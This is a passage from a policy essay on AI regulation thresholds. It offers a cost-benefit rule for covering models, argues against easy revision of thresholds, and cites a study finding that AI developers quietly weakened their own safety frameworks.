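
If a threshold catches a harmless model, the developer pays for unnecessary work and the regulator has less time for other models. If it misses a dangerous one, the cost falls mostly on the public. A simple rule for weighing the two is to cover a model when

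p × L × r > c

Here p is the chance that the model causes a disaster, L is the loss if it does, r is the share of that risk that the duties remove, and c is what the duties cost. If the loss is $1 billion and the duties remove a fifth of the risk, duties that cost $5 million are worth imposing on a model with more than a 2.5 percent chance of causing the disaster. If they cost $100,000, the threshold falls to 0.05 percent.

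Nobody knows p for a real model, and dollars are a poor measure of deaths. But the formula explains why people who argue over a single number often have two different duties in mind. For example, developers who object to yearly audits at 10^25 may accept a short notification at the same level.

### The case against easy revision

If a threshold changes often, developers can no longer look it up once and plan around it for years. Small companies suffer most because they can't afford to follow every consultation. Each review also gives lobbyists another chance to influence the threshold. A government that would never openly repeal a safety law could get much of the same result by raising the threshold in a technical annex.

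There is some evidence that easy revision leads to quiet weakening. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive versions of the safety frameworks that AI developers write for themselves. Of the changes, 75 percent weakened or removed a commitment. The developers' published accounts failed to clearly identify 64 percent of the important changes, or 30 percent on a more lenient reading. They left out weakenings more often than improvements (70 percent versus 52 percent).

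A language model did the first round of coding, and no other person coded the changes independently of Zhu, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Companies revising their own promises also face fewer checks than a regulator changing a public rule. Still, the pattern is a reason to distrust any trigger that refers to a developer's own framework. Zhu points out that the EU and California already impose duties when a developer revises its framework, but do not require it to list every change. A complete list would include inconvenient changes that a justification can leave out.

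Regulators could follow the same rule by publishing, with each proposed threshold, which known models would come into or fall out of scope and which duties each would gain or lose. An increase would then be hard to present as a technical update. Arnold and Bernardo would also write the law's purpose into the power to revise it, for example by limiting updates to models that are the most advanced in at least one field or that materially increase a specified risk. A court could then strike down a change that plainly served some other purpose.

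Minimum periods between changes would restore some certainty, and small steps would make each review less contentious. On Kumar and Manning's forecast, doubling the threshold would change the status of four or five new models a year. If a regulator instead waited several years and then raised it a hundredfold, the status of about 30 a year would change, and the regulator could expect far more lobbying.

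None of this would stop a government determined to weaken the law. A fixed number wouldn't either, since the government could decline to enforce it or persuade the legislature to repeal it.
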